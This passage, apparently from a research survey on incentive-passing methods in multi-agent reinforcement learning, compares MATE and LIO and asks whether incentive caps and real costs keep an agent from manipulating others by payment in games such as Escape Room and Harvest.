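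In MATE, a dissatisfied recipient sends back a penalty. This is the closest thing to a right of refusal that researchers have tested, but the recipient keeps the token, so the penalty is more like a fine. Phan and colleagues let one agent break the rules in ways that avoided such penalties. In the four-agent Coin game, the group did worse than when everyone complied, but still better than selfish learners. In 12-agent Harvest, there was no loss. The tests did not include an agent that uses payments to lead others into a bad deal.

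MATE also limits each agent to gaining at most two tokens or losing at most one per step. Phan and colleagues warn that if the token is much larger than the game's biggest penalty, a single agent may learn to "bribe" all the others. The idling they saw with the largest token also supports having a limit.

LIO also has a maximum incentive, but it is part of the giver's network, so a manipulator can remove it. A recipient would need to enforce its own limit by ignoring anything above it. With a limit of 2 in the five-step Escape Room, an agent that left at the first step would forgo at most 8 in later incentives from one manipulator, less than the reward of 10 it gets at the door. The limit would protect an agent at the lever less well, because that agent doesn't get the 10 and might still prefer to keep the episode going.

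### Does a real cost restrain exploitation?

Charging agents the full price of their payments would make exploitation more selective. It would deter the manipulative robot from sending so many payments, because they would cost far more than it could earn in Escape Room. Only an agent with some motive outside the game would still send them.

Charging an agent the full price of its incentives would not stop manipulation that has a large effect for a small payment. Eidenbenz and colleagues measure this with "malicious leverage", the players' loss minus what the payer spends. In the prisoners' example, the players lose two years and the chief spends nothing, so the leverage is two years. A self-interested incentiviser compares its spending with its own gain, so even a large loss to the recipient does not deter it.

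A recipient can also get a bad deal because incentives are costly to give. In Guruganesh and colleagues' example, the employer stops paying halfway through only because pay is expensive. If pay cost it nothing, the employer would gain by keeping the worker at full effort, and the worker would keep earning 1/6 per round. LIO's cost term had a similar effect on the underpaid lever agent in the asymmetric Escape Room.
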